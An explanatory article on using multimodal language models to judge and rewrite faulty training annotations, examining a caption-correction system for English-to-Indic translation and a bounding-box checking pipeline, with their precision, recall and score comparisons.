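# Using a multimodal language model as a judge to detect and rewrite errors in training data: routing, agreement with humans and failure modes

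## What the judge is asked to do, and why the image matters

A multimodal language model takes images, and sometimes audio or video, along with text, and answers in text. Developers use such models to check other models' training data. The checking model receives an image and its annotation, such as a label, a caption or the answer to a question, and judges whether the two match. If they do not, a second program can write a replacement annotation, and the corrected data then go into training.

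The attraction of using a model as a judge is that it can check datasets too large for people to check by hand. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes how seven student volunteers took about two years to check all 400,000 pages in a standard collection of scanned documents. Few datasets will ever be checked that way. The risk is that the judge's mistaken corrections end up in the next model's training data as easily as its good ones.

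### Training examples and how errors enter them

A training example pairs an input with the output that the model should produce. An image classifier learns from photographs, each paired with the name of a category. For an object detector, each photograph is paired with a set of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each labelled with the name of the object inside it. A captioning model learns from pictures paired with sentences, and a translation system learns from paired sentences in two languages, sometimes with the picture they describe. Training pushes the model's outputs towards the recorded ones, even when those are wrong.

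Some errors come from the people who label the data. Datasets often rely on crowd work, in which many paid or volunteer annotators each label a small share of the items. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) generated yes/no questions from the annotations of two public image collections, COCO and GQA. They show a photograph of a plate of chicken whose stored label lists a sandwich on the plate. One of the two researchers checked 100 questions that a model had apparently answered wrongly. The stored label was wrong in 37 cases, the model was wrong in 45, and 18 were ambiguous. The 37% is not an error rate for the collections as a whole, because a correct answer scored against a wrong label counts as a failure, which makes wrong labels more common among a model's apparent failures.

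Even careful annotators can produce wrong labels. The document collection that Larson and Leach examined came out of lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and its creators never published definitions of its 16 categories. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, with rates ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters. The errors also followed a pattern, as 84% of the 3,878 "letters" that the reviewers moved to another category were memos. Careful relabelling does not always help either. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators rechecked 1,894 difficult photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and found that trained annotators' earlier corrections were completely wrong for 50.6% of them. In another group of 1,078 difficult photographs, the figure was 8.7%.

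Boxes can be wrong in more ways than labels can. *AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2025) uses street scenes recorded for self-driving cars and distinguishes four faults: a box in the wrong place, a box with the wrong name, an object without a box, and a box that should not be there. A box marked "car" that covers half the car and a stretch of empty road has the right name but is still a bad example, because a detector trained on it learns the wrong outline.

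Machine translation is another source of errors. *Hindi Visual Genome* (Parida, Bojar and Dash, 2019) machine-translated 31,525 short English captions, each describing a region of a picture, into Hindi. Volunteers then edited the translations with the picture in view, and the researchers checked the edited files. *Hausa Visual Genome* (2022) used Google Translate and volunteer editors in the same way, with a second check on 3,500 of its 32,923 captions. Any mistake that the editors miss stays in the data. For instance, the English word "mouse" has different Hindi translations for the animal and the computer device. If the caption of an office desk uses the word for the animal, it is a mistranslation, even if the Hindi sentence is fluent.

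Finally, models write a growing share of the text, and they invent details. *Symbal* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model-written radiology report that mentions an enlarged heart when the X-ray shows no sign of one. This error may recur wherever the X-ray shows a pacemaker, because patients with pacemakers often have enlarged hearts. That link also makes the invented detail plausible and hard to catch. Such errors spread to new models because developers train them on public image collections with model-written captions.

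### What only the picture can settle

*A Picture is Worth a Thousand (Correct) Captions* (Betala, Raj and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for correcting translated captions, and uses the word "dish" to show why its checking model needs to see the image. In an English caption, "dish" may mean the food or the container. If the translation uses a word for food, someone with only the two sentences can confirm that the translation is possible, but they need the picture to know whether it is right.

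To find words of this kind, Parida and colleagues machine-translated 3.15 million distinct English captions into Hindi, collected the Hindi words used to translate each English word, and searched for English words whose Hindi translations fell into clearly separate groups of meaning. After a manual check, they kept 19 words, among them "court", "stand", "block" and "penalty", and assembled a test set of 1,400 captions that contain them. One picture for "penalty" shows a street sign warning of a fine for honking, and another shows the penalty box on a football pitch.

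The same example also shows that the image is not always needed. Parida and colleagues concede that the first picture's caption also contains the word "street" and the second's contains "white lined", and that a translation program can often pick the right sense from such neighbouring words without the picture. They did not have enough data to restrict the test to captions whose text leaves the meaning open. So the number of captions that need the image to be translated correctly is probably well below the number that contain an ambiguous word.

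The case is simpler for labels, boxes and captions, because the image is the evidence for whether they are correct. A program that reads only text can catch an empty caption, broken grammar or two sentences that contradict each other. It cannot tell whether the label "sandwich" matches the food on the plate, or whether "the heart is enlarged" in a radiology report matches the image. Even with the image in view, competent people disagree about some cases.

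### From selection to training

The judge is the model that decides whether a training example is correct, often giving a reason and a confidence score. A flag is the judge's decision that an example is wrong. Flags may be mistaken, so they are best treated as claims rather than proof. The corrector is the model or tool that writes the replacement.

There are two common ways to question the judge. Vasa and colleagues show it the existing annotation by drawing the box on a cropped part of the image, then ask whether the box contains the named object and, if so, fits it well enough. Qi and Wang hide the annotation. Their judges answer a yes/no question from the image alone, and a program compares the answer with the stored label. Hiding the label keeps it from influencing the verdict, but the comparison is this easy only when the answers are short, because a photograph has many correct captions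 and two of them may share almost no words.

A full system has six steps: select, judge, route, rewrite, re-check and train. An example of an error is a Hindi caption that describes a meal when the photograph shows an empty ceramic dish.

The first step, triage, selects the examples worth a closer look. It might pick out captions that score badly on a simple measure of fit with their images, so that a large model doesn't have to run on everything. The judge then inspects the image, the English caption and the translation, and flags the translation as wrong because the picture shows a container and no food.

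Next the system chooses a route for the example, which can be to keep it, rewrite it with a particular tool, delete it or send it to a person. The right route depends on why the example was flagged. A specialist tool, a model built for one task such as translation or text recognition, could fix a clumsy sentence. But "dish" would still be ambiguous to a translation tool that reads only the English, and the tool might well choose the meal again. This caption should go to a corrector that can see the picture.

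A model or a person then re-checks the rewritten caption before it goes into training, because the corrector can introduce mistakes of its own. Published systems often leave out a step. Betala and colleagues, for example, send every non-empty caption to the judge without triage.

Precision and recall measure how well the judge finds errors. Precision is the share of flags that are real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that the judge flags. If 100 of 1,000 captions are wrong and the judge flags 80 captions, 60 of them correctly, precision is 60/80, or 75%, and recall is 60/100, or 60%. The judge has then sent 20 correct captions to be rewritten needlessly and left 40 errors in the training data. A developer can usually raise one measure by lowering the other. For instance, acting only on high-confidence flags tends to raise precision and lower recall.

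Computing both numbers requires knowing which annotations are actually wrong. Either people check a set of examples, or researchers deliberately add mistakes to clean data and count how many the judge finds. Vasa and colleagues did the latter, corrupting around 30% of the annotations in one test set. Injected errors make scoring easy and exact, but the score applies to natural errors only to the extent that the two kinds of error are similar. A randomly shifted box may be a poor substitute for a natural error such as confusing letters with memos.

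### Correcting data is not grading answers

Researchers also use multimodal models to grade the answers of other models, and the word "judge" covers both jobs. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested models on three grading tasks: scoring an answer about an image from one to five, picking the better of two answers, and ranking several answers by quality. The models agreed most closely with human judgements when picking the better of two answers and did markedly worse at the other two tasks. A judge of training data usually has one record and one image, with no second answer to compare, so its job is closer to the scoring task.

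The larger difference between grading and data correction is the effect of a mistake. A wrong grade misrepresents an answer without changing it, while a wrong verdict in data correction changes what the next model learns. If the judge lets the sandwich label through, training on it "teaches the model to contradict the image", as Qi and Wang put it. If the judge flags a correct label, the corrector may replace it with a false one, and later users have reason to trust the data more because it has supposedly been checked. Grades can also affect training, since developers sometimes use them as a reward signal, but in data correction every verdict affects it.

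### Earlier methods

Automatic searches for label errors predate multimodal judges. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) uses a classifier's predicted probabilities for items it was not trained on. Each category's threshold is the average probability the classifier gives that category across the items labelled with it. If the most probable category above its threshold differs from an item's label, the method treats the item as a likely error and removes it before the final training run. Later methods compare image and text directly, using models such as CLIP that convert pictures and sentences into lists of numbers so that matching pairs lie close together. *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2024) learns a positive and a negative text prompt for each category and keeps an example only if its image lies closer to the positive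 one. *LEMON* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2025) looks for mismatched image-caption pairs, such as a photograph of a train with a caption about a plane. It gives each pair a score *s* = *d* + β*s*ₙ + γ*s*ₘ, where *d* is the distance between image and caption, *s*ₙ measures how far the caption lies from the captions of similar images, *s*ₘ measures how far the image lies from the images of similar captions, and β and γ weight these two comparisons.

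These methods vary in how well they detect errors. Larson and Leach ran confident learning on the test portion of their document collection with eleven different classifiers, and found recall of 10.5% to 22.8% and precision of 39.7% to 57.1%. The most accurate classifier had the lowest recall. In their view, a classifier trained on thousands of memos labelled "letter" learns the mistaken convention and reproduces it with confidence. Similarity works much better on everyday photographs. In tests with swapped captions, the method of Zhang and colleagues ranked a wrong caption as more suspicious than a correct one 95.6% of the time on COCO, but only 70.4% of the time on chest X-rays. Chance would give 50%. The first multimodal judges were not obviously better at finding errors. When Zhang's team prompted LLaVA, an early open multimodal model, to do the same job, it scored 80.3% on COCO and 53.9%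 on the X-rays.

The older methods could not explain an error or write a replacement. Confident learning comes closest. When it flagged a document page for which the reviewers had found a better category, the classifier's prediction matched that category in 67% to 89% of cases, depending on the classifier. But this works only when the right answer is on a fixed list, and there is no such list for captions. A similarity score may be low because one noun is wrong or because the caption belongs to another picture, and a developer who has only the score can do little except drop the pair, including a good photograph. A multimodal judge can produce an explanation, for example that the caption mentions a plane while the picture shows a train. A corrector can use that explanation to rewrite the caption, and a person can check it against the picture.

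## A complete system: correcting translated image captions

Betala and colleagues built their system for a contest at the 2025 Workshop on Asian Translation (WAT), in which teams translated short English image captions into Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam and Odia. They published their prompts, the number of captions they changed and the translation scores with and without the changes, so readers can follow the data from the first judgement to the trained translator. Two other teams trained on the same captions without correcting them, and their results provide a comparison.

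*Findings of WAT2025 English-to-Indic Multimodal Translation Task* (Parida and Bojar, 2025) describes three tracks. Teams translate the English caption without the picture in the first, write a caption from the picture alone in the second, and have both in the third. Betala and colleagues entered the first, text-only track, so their finished translator takes no images as input. They used the images only to clean the captions it was trained on.

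Each training record consists of a rectangular region of a photograph, an English caption of about five words, and a translation. There are 28,928 regions with translations into all four languages, which makes 115,712 translated captions. The Hindi captions are the machine translations that Parida and colleagues had volunteers edit. But according to *Bengali Visual Genome 1.0*, native speakers translated the Bengali captions while looking at the images, using no translation software.

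Before building the system, a team member who is a native Hindi speaker read a random sample of 1,000 Hindi training captions. The reviewer found plain mistranslations, ambiguous words translated in the wrong sense, and phrasing that native speakers would not use. Some captions had more than one of these problems. The team gives no counts, so we can't tell from the review how common the errors are. Correcting nearly 29,000 captions per language by hand would have cost too much, so the team turned to an automatic judge.

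### The judge and its instructions

The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and inexpensive multimodal model from Google. It receives the English caption, one translation and the part of the photograph that the caption describes. It returns four things:

- a status, either "correct" or "incorrect"
- a reason, if the status is "incorrect"
- a confidence score between 0 and 1
- an explanation of one or two sentences that names the specific problem

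Cropping the photograph isolates the right object but removes its surroundings. Kumar, Gain and colleagues (2025), in *Does Vision Still Help?*, also had to choose between the crop and the full image in their entry to the contest. They note that the full image may offer useful context as well as irrelevant detail, and their system picks whichever version matches the caption better. For a judge, losing the surroundings could matter with words such as "beside" and "above", since the crop may leave out the other object.

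The model is prompted to check whether the translation correctly represents the image and conveys the meaning of the English caption. It sorts each translation that fails into one of two categories. The first, "visual context needed", covers words with several meanings, terms whose gender depends on the person shown, spatial terms, physical attributes such as colour and number, and the type of object. The second, "poor translation", covers wrong meanings, missing information, severe grammatical errors, completely unnatural phrasing, and text in the wrong script.

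These categories overlap. Suppose a red car in the English caption becomes a blue one in the Hindi translation. Colour is listed under visual context, but this error is also a wrong meaning, and anyone who can read both sentences would notice it without the image. The number of captions in the visual category is therefore a poor estimate of how many need the image.

The prompt's two tests can also conflict. If the English caption describes a brown dog but the photograph shows a black one, a faithful Hindi translation misrepresents the image. The prompt has no rule for this case. A corrector that follows the image would write the Hindi word for "black", which would be right for training a captioning model but would teach a text-only translator to mistranslate "brown". Betala and colleagues do not report how many English captions contain this kind of error.

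The prompt also lists differences that the judge should ignore: punctuation, optional articles and particles, alternative correct word orders, and small variations in postpositions, which work like English prepositions but follow the noun. Betala and colleagues wanted to avoid paying for needless corrections and, more importantly, to avoid making good translations worse.

A second safeguard uses the confidence score, a number that the judge itself produces along with its verdict. If the judge flags a caption with a confidence below 0.7, the system leaves the caption unchanged. No person reviews it, and it stays in the training data, treated the same as a caption that the judge considers correct. The team reports no test of whether 0.7 is a good threshold.

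### One caption down each route

A judged caption can take one of three routes. Two of the captions below come from other contestants' papers, so their routes are inferred from the prompt's rules rather than taken from the system's recorded decisions.

The first caption is "the orange colored traffic cone". *OdiaGenAI's Participation at WAT 2025* (Dhal, Sekhar and colleagues, 2025) prints the contest data's Hindi translation next to the output of the paper's own model. The contest's translation leaves out *ka*, a small word that links the colour to the cone, so the model's version is more grammatical, as Dhal and colleagues say. But the meaning is clear without *ka*, and the judge's instructions are to overlook particles and minor variations in postpositions. The judge should therefore mark the caption correct, and it would go into training unchanged. The system leaves in some of the awkward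 phrasing that the Hindi reviewer noticed, but it makes fewer unnecessary rewrites.

The second caption is the earlier example in which the Hindi translation turns an empty "dish" into a meal. The judge should return "incorrect" with "visual context needed" as the reason. If its confidence is at least 0.7, the caption goes to GPT-4o-mini, a small multimodal model from OpenAI. This corrector receives the cropped image, the English caption and the old translation, with a warning that the old translation may be wrong and an instruction to "trust the IMAGE first". It writes a new Hindi caption and briefly explains what it changed.

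The corrector's prompt also gives target lengths. Hindi and Odia captions should have about as many words as the English, Bengali captions about 20% fewer and Malayalam captions about 25% fewer. Betala and colleagues took these figures from the averages in the existing data and only speculate that they help. The averages may suit most captions, but with a five-word caption, a corrector that aims for four words might drop an adjective.

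The third caption, "date when taken in yellow", describes the yellow date stamp on a photograph. Kumar and colleagues show that its Bengali translation follows the English word by word and means roughly "date when yellow is taken". A judge could reasonably call this a poor translation, and the caption would then go to IndicTrans2, a translation model built for Indian languages. IndicTrans2 translates the English from scratch, without using the picture or the judge's explanation.

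For an ordinary mistranslation this should work well, because IndicTrans2 is good at translation and takes less compute to run than a multimodal model. The date stamp is harder because the English is so compressed that, as with "dish", a tool without the photograph could repeat the mistake. Kumar and colleagues' text-only translator, which they built on the older IndicTrans and trained on the uncorrected captions, produced exactly the same faulty Bengali. The judge's choice of category therefore matters as much as its detection of the error.

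The three missing captions skip the judge and go to GPT-4o-mini. The correctors' replacement captions go into the training set, and neither the judge nor a person checks them.

### What the system changed

The system changed 19,806 of the 115,712 captions, or 17.1%.

| Language | Captions changed | Share of captions | Regenerated with the image | Retranslated from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4,727 | 16.3% | 1,314 | 3,412 |
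| Bengali | 4,648 | 16.1% | 1,436 | 3,211 |
| Malayalam | 6,945 | 24.0% | 1,507 | 5,438 |
| Odia | 3,486 | 12.1% | 1,033 | 2,452 |
| All four | 19,806 | 17.1% | 5,290 | 14,513 |

The last two columns leave out the three missing captions. Of all the changes, 26.7% went to GPT-4o-mini because of visual ambiguity and 73.3% went to IndicTrans2. The visual route handled less than 5% of the captions in the whole dataset.

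Most of the difference between languages comes from retranslation. Between 3.6% (Odia) and 5.2% (Malayalam) of captions went through the visual route, while between 8.5% and 18.8% were retranslated. We would expect this if the visual category mostly catches ambiguous English words. All four datasets use the same images apart from a handful, according to ÚFAL, the institute at Charles University in Prague that hosts the contest's web page. Ambiguous words such as "dish" or "court" therefore cause trouble in every language, but the quality of each translation depends on who made it.

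Betala and colleagues suggest that the correction rates vary because the datasets were made in different ways. The Hindi and Bengali figures don't fit this very well, because one set began as machine translation and the other as human translation, yet the system changed almost the same share of each. Perhaps the two methods produce equally many errors. The rate may also partly depend on the judge. A model that is weaker in Malayalam, for example, might flag more good Malayalam captions. A correction rate counts changes, not errors, so it can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

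The paper's table lists the other 95,906 captions as "correct", but they include every caption that the judge flagged with a confidence below 0.7, along with any errors it missed.

### Training with and without the corrections

To find out whether the changes helped, Betala and colleagues trained one translation model on the original captions and another on the corrected ones. Both started from a 200-million-parameter version of IndicTrans2 and used the same settings, so the training captions were the only intended difference.

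They trained with Low-Rank Adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and learns a small addition to them. For a matrix of parameters *W*, LoRA learns two much thinner matrices *B* and *A*, and the model uses *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*. They set *r*, which determines how thin the matrices are, to 16 and the scaling factor α to 32. This gave about 0.8 million trainable parameters, or 0.4% of the model. They trained each translator on all four languages together, with three passes through the data.

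The contest has two test sets. The evaluation set contains 1,595 captions chosen at random, and the challenge set contains 1,400 captions with ambiguous English words. An automatic system compared each translation with a single reference translation to calculate BLEU and RIBES scores.

BLEU measures how many short word sequences in the output also appear in the reference. If *p*₁ is the share of matching single words, *p*₂ the share of matching two-word sequences, and so on up to four, then

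BLEU = 100 × *BP* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

*BP*, the brevity penalty, equals 1 when the output is longer than the reference and *e*^(1 − *R*/*C*) otherwise, where *R* is the length of the reference and *C* the length of the output. If the reference is "a small white dish" and the output is "a small white bowl", three of the four words match, as do two of the three pairs and one of the two triples, but the single four-word sequence does not. BLEU adds up the matches over the whole test set before calculating the shares, so one caption with no four-word match does not reduce the score to zero. But a short caption loses a large share of its matches when one word differs, even if that word is a good synonym.

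RIBES puts more weight on word order. It matches the words found in both the output and the reference, then calculates the share of pairs of these words that appear in the same order in both. With the usual settings, it multiplies that share by *P*^0.25 × *BP*^0.10, where *P* is the share of output words that match the reference. The result lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better for both measures.

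The preprint of Betala and colleagues gives the RIBES scores to four decimal places, which is enough to see the direction of each change.

| Language and test set | BLEU, original | BLEU, corrected | Change | RIBES, original | RIBES, corrected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, evaluation | 42.10 | 42.10 | 0.00 | 0.8148 | 0.8169 | +0.0021 |
| Hindi, challenge | 53.90 | 54.00 | +0.10 | 0.8668 | 0.8648 | −0.0020 |
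| Bengali, evaluation | 42.00 | 43.30 | +1.30 | 0.7590 | 0.7704 | +0.0114 |
| Bengali, challenge | 44.90 | 45.60 | +0.70 | 0.8126 | 0.8089 | −0.0037 |
| Odia, evaluation | 41.00 | 41.60 | +0.60 | 0.8466 | 0.8459 | −0.0007 |
| Odia, challenge | 40.10 | 40.00 | −0.10 | 0.8727 | 0.8703 | −0.0024 |

BLEU rose in four of the six comparisons, stayed level in one and fell in one. RIBES fell in four, including all three challenge sets. The team did not submit an entry for Malayalam, the language with the most corrections, because it ran out of time and resources.

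Betala and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent, which is true of Bengali BLEU but not of the table as a whole. They also report only one training run for each version of the data. Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical captions can produce slightly different scores. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much scores would vary by chance. The changes of 0.10 in BLEU and most of the changes in RIBES are small enough that chance may explain them.

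The largest gain also conflicts with the official results. For the Bengali evaluation set, Parida and Bojar list this team with a BLEU of 42.00 and a RIBES of 0.7704. Betala and colleagues give the same RIBES score to the translator trained on corrected captions, but with a BLEU of 43.30. In their table, 42.00 belongs to the translator trained on the original captions. One of the two documents must have matched the scores wrongly. If Betala and colleagues swapped the two BLEU scores, the gain of 1.30 is a loss. If they swapped the two RIBES scores, the BLEU gain is real but RIBES fell in five of the six comparisons. The error could equally be in the official table. The average BLEU gain over the other five comparisons is 0.26.

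### What could explain the gains

The correction rate does not explain why some languages gained more than others. Betala and colleagues' main explanation is that correction helps most when a dataset has a moderate number of errors and helps less when the data are already clean. But the system changed 16.3% of Hindi captions and 16.1% of Bengali captions, and Hindi gained almost nothing while Bengali gained 1.30 and 0.70. They call the Hindi data "relatively clean" and the Bengali rate "moderate", although the Hindi rate is slightly higher. Odia had the lowest rate of all, yet it gained more than Hindi on the evaluation set.

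They also suggest that Bengali benefited from a balanced mix of corrections, 31% visual and 69% retranslated. But the mix was nearly the same for Odia and Hindi, with visual shares of about 30% and 28%. Also, a single translator was trained on all four languages together, so a change in its Bengali output could come partly from corrections to the Malayalam or Hindi captions. Training a separate translator for each language would have avoided this uncertainty.

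Another possible explanation is that the replacement captions were probably similar to what the model trained on them would have written anyway. IndicTrans2 wrote 73.3% of the replacements, and the model was a small, "distilled" version of IndicTrans2, meaning that its developers had trained it to imitate a larger model. Training on the replacements would therefore change it less than training on the original captions. If the model was already good, that could raise its score even if some of the originals were good too.

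Betala and colleagues' comparison shows the effect of the whole system but cannot separate the judge's contribution from that of the retranslation. It would help to retranslate a random 17% of captions with IndicTrans2, flagged or not, and see if the gain is similar. It would also help to test deleting the flagged captions instead of rewriting them. They report neither experiment, and they give no score for the model before any training on the captions.

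The value of the image is just as uncertain. The team takes the challenge-set results as evidence that corrections made with the image meet a real need, but those results are gains of 0.10 and 0.70 and a loss of 0.10, and they combine the effects of both correctors. Visual corrections are also of limited use to the finished translator, because it translates captions without seeing the picture. Suppose GPT-4o-mini has replaced the Hindi word for a meal with the word for a container. When "dish" appears in a new caption, the translator can choose the right sense only if a neighbouring word, such as "ceramic", indicates it.

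ÚFAL notes that such clues are common even in the challenge set. A text-only translator can therefore learn something from the visual corrections. But a judge without the image could use the same clues to catch some of these errors, and the team did not run such a judge for comparison.

Kumar and colleagues compared translation with and without images. Adding image features to their translator lowered BLEU in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.65 points on average on the evaluation sets and 0.40 on the challenge sets. The exception was the Hindi challenge set, where BLEU rose by 0.50. Translating a caption is a different task from checking one, and their method of combining image and text may not have been the best. Even so, the result suggests that the English text is usually enough for these captions.

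### How much the scores can tell

The test references have the same problems as the training captions because the same people produced both in the same way. Betala and colleagues cleaned only the training set. They argue that this hides part of their improvement, since a better translation loses points when it differs from a bad reference. The date-stamp caption is an example from Kumar and colleagues' test results. Their text-only translator reproduced the faulty Bengali reference word for word and received full credit, while their image-based translator came closer to the real meaning and lost points.

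This is a fair objection to BLEU, but it does not follow that clean references would show a larger gain. That depends on whether the corrected captions are better, which the test was supposed to measure. The team also suggests running their own system on the test references as an alternative to correction by native speakers. This would make the problem worse, because many of the new references would come from IndicTrans2, giving an unfair advantage to a translator trained on IndicTrans2's output.

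The gains from correcting captions look smaller beside the other entries' scores. On the Odia evaluation set, the translator trained on corrected captions scored 41.60, while Dhal and colleagues reached 62.90 and Kumar and colleagues 64.30 without correcting the captions. The gaps were smaller but still clear in Hindi, where the two teams scored 45.10 and 45.40 against 42.10, and in Bengali, where both scored 49.50 against 43.30.

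Betala and colleagues attribute part of the gap to LoRA and expect that training all the parameters would bring out more of the benefit of clean data. But LoRA alone can't explain the gap, because Dhal and colleagues also used it, with the same *r* and on the same kinds of layers, and trained 0.38% of the parameters. Any of several other differences could have contributed. Dhal and colleagues used a model about 16 times as large, with 3.3 billion parameters. They also added 100,000 sentence pairs per language from another collection, trained a separate translator for each language and used a learning rate almost seven times as high.

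The low Odia score may even mean that the comparison was a weak test of the corrections. Dhal and colleagues' largest improvement during training was in Odia, so there was apparently much to learn from the Odia captions. A translator that remains more than 20 points behind may have learned little from them, and if so, changing 12% of them could hardly make a visible difference. The small gains would then be little evidence for or against the corrections.

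People who read the languages could settle much of this, but none of them has judged the output. On its contest page, ÚFAL promised manual evaluation if speakers were available. Parida and Bojar report that the participants had asked for it, but the organisers did not have time to do it.

Betala and colleagues concede that automated correction "cannot perfectly replicate human judgment" and may introduce errors into translations that were already good. They are surely right, although the fall of 0.10 they cite on the Odia challenge set is too small to show it. They name evaluation by native speakers as future work. The 1,000 Hindi captions that one of them had already read would be a good place to start, with two checks that the team does not report. Marking each caption as right or wrong and comparing the marks with the judge's flags would give the judge's precision and recall for Hindi.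 Reading the replacements for the flagged captions would show how many the correctors had fixed and how many they had made worse.

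## Finding the errors: a cheap first pass and a judge that looks at the image

Betala and colleagues used no triage and did not report how many of their judge's flags were right. Vasa and colleagues, a team led from Mercedes-Benz, did both for bounding boxes with AutoVDC, which uses an ordinary object detector for triage and a multimodal model as the judge. They tested it mainly on injected errors.

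### From a mismatch to a verdict

AutoVDC runs a detector called DETR on each image and compares its boxes with the human ones. The measure of agreement is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap / total area that they cover together

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. AutoVDC accepts a human-labeled box if the detector predicted a box of the same class whose IoU with it is at least 0.65. Boxes can therefore differ slightly and still match. For example, two 100-pixel-wide squares, one shifted 20 pixels to the right of the other, have an IoU of 8,000/12,000, or 0.67.

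All other cases go to the judge. The detector and the annotator may agree on an object's location but not its label, such as "van" or "car". An annotator's box may match none of the detector's predictions, or the detector may confidently predict an object where the annotators drew no box. Either could be wrong in each case, since detectors also miss distant pedestrians and mistake shadows for cars.

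The system then asks the judge whether the disputed box contains the named object and fits it. If the annotators drew no box, the system shows the judge the detector's box instead and treats a "yes" as an annotation error.

A detector trained on flawed labels can still reveal the errors in them, because models tend to learn general patterns early in training and memorise individual exceptions later. A detector that has seen thousands of correctly labelled cars will probably predict "car" for one labelled "tram". *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared ways of using this effect in classification. The most reliable method takes the highest score among the other classes and subtracts the score of the recorded class, so a positive result means that the model scores another class above the recorded one. The paper calculated this margin from predictions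 averaged over all of training, including the early period before the model had memorised the errors.

An annotation may still be correct when a model disagrees with it. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) studies models that draw a box around the object a phrase describes. Among items with re-checked annotations, about a third of the cases in which a model seemed to have boxed the wrong object had faulty annotations. In the other two thirds, the re-check gave no reason to doubt the annotation.

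### Which errors the judge notices

Vasa and colleagues ran their main test on KITTI, a dataset of street scenes. They removed heavily obscured objects and corrupted around 30% of the test annotations, split evenly among four kinds of error. The table gives each judge's recall on only the errors that the first pass sent to it.

| Judge | Extra box | Missing box | Wrong class | Misplaced box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
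| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| ViP-LLaVA | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Llama, as released | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Llama, fine-tuned with written reasoning | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

GPT-4.1 caught 95% of the wrong classes but only 59% of the misplaced boxes. DeepSeek-VL2 was nearly perfect on missing boxes but caught almost none of the misplaced ones. A tendency to answer "yes" could explain this, because a judge that approved every box would find all the missing ones, where "yes" is correct, and none of the misplaced ones. But DeepSeek-VL2 did reject many boxes with the wrong name, so it may have ignored only the second half of the question, whether the box fits.

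Vasa and colleagues then fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a separate part of KITTI in which they had corrupted half the annotations. They trained one version to give only a verdict and another to give a verdict with written reasoning. Recall on misplaced boxes rose from 0.14 to 0.85 with verdicts alone and to 0.90 with reasoning. Most of the gain therefore came from the fine-tuning, although the team calls fine-tuning with reasoning essential for this kind of error. Reasoning did more to protect good data, reducing the number of valid boxes the system removed from 67 to 46.

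All the judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may need less help, as Vasa and colleagues expect. The weakness is still worth testing for, because it can go unnoticed in a judge's overall score. DeepSeek-VL2 had the highest precision of any judge, 0.99, but the full system built on it missed 45% of the errors.

### What the first pass saves and what it loses

Both stages must catch an error for the system to find it. If the first pass selects a share *r*₁ of the errors and the judge flags a share *r*₂ of those, the system's recall is *r*₁ × *r*₂. On KITTI this was 0.96 × 0.96, or 0.92.

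Vasa and colleagues also tried a harder case, nuImages, which has more than 800,000 boxes in 23 classes. They corrupted about 15% of the annotations and deliberately trained the detector on corrupted labels too. The first pass had a recall of 0.86, which is the most the whole system could have reached even with a perfect judge. The fine-tuned judge had a recall of 0.89, so the system's recall was 0.77.

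The judge improved precision much more. Of the annotations that the first pass selected, 19% were wrong, compared with 78% of those that the judge then flagged. This improvement depended on fine-tuning, because without it the Llama model's precision was 30%.

On this dataset, the first pass reduced the judge's workload by only about a third, though Vasa and colleagues describe the reduction as substantial. About 15 of every 100 annotations were wrong, and the first pass selected 13 of those. If those 13 made up 19% of the selection, the judge had to inspect about 68 of every 100 annotations. A better detector or cleaner data would leave the judge fewer annotations to inspect.

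A first pass can miss many errors. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers search 1,497 KITTI images for pedestrians, then had at least 11 people check each one they found. Among pedestrians at least 25 pixels high on whom the checkers largely agreed, 330 had no box in the original data or a badly misplaced one. The detector YOLOX found 186 of these errors, and Cascade R-CNN found 260. A judge given only the cases YOLOX flagged would therefore miss at least 44% of the errors, however accurately it judged those cases. With smaller pedestrians included, the first pass missed up to 66%.

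Letting more cases through the first pass catches more errors but gives the judge more boxes to inspect. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, tested this with Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects named in text. They listed every prediction on KITTI that had no matching human box. The list contained practically all the errors, but only 1.8% of its entries were errors, so a judge would have to inspect about 56 boxes to find one. Ranking the list by the detector's confidence and keeping only the top entries gave 62% recall and 57% precision at the cutoff that best balanced the two. Three methods designed to find label errors did worse than this ranking on all four datasets in the study.

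Triage takes less computation when it doesn't need a detector trained on the data. In *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets*, Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2026) cropped each box and used a ready-made image model to turn the crop into a list of numbers. They then compared the box's label with the labels of the ten most similar crops. This took between 5 and 16 minutes for more than 43,000 boxes, depending on the image model. The method works well for wrong labels, since a cat labelled "dog" will mostly resemble crops labelled "cat". But it misses many misplaced boxes, because a crop of three quarters of a car still looks like a car. It can't find missing boxes because there is nothing to crop.

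### Why precision falls when errors are rare

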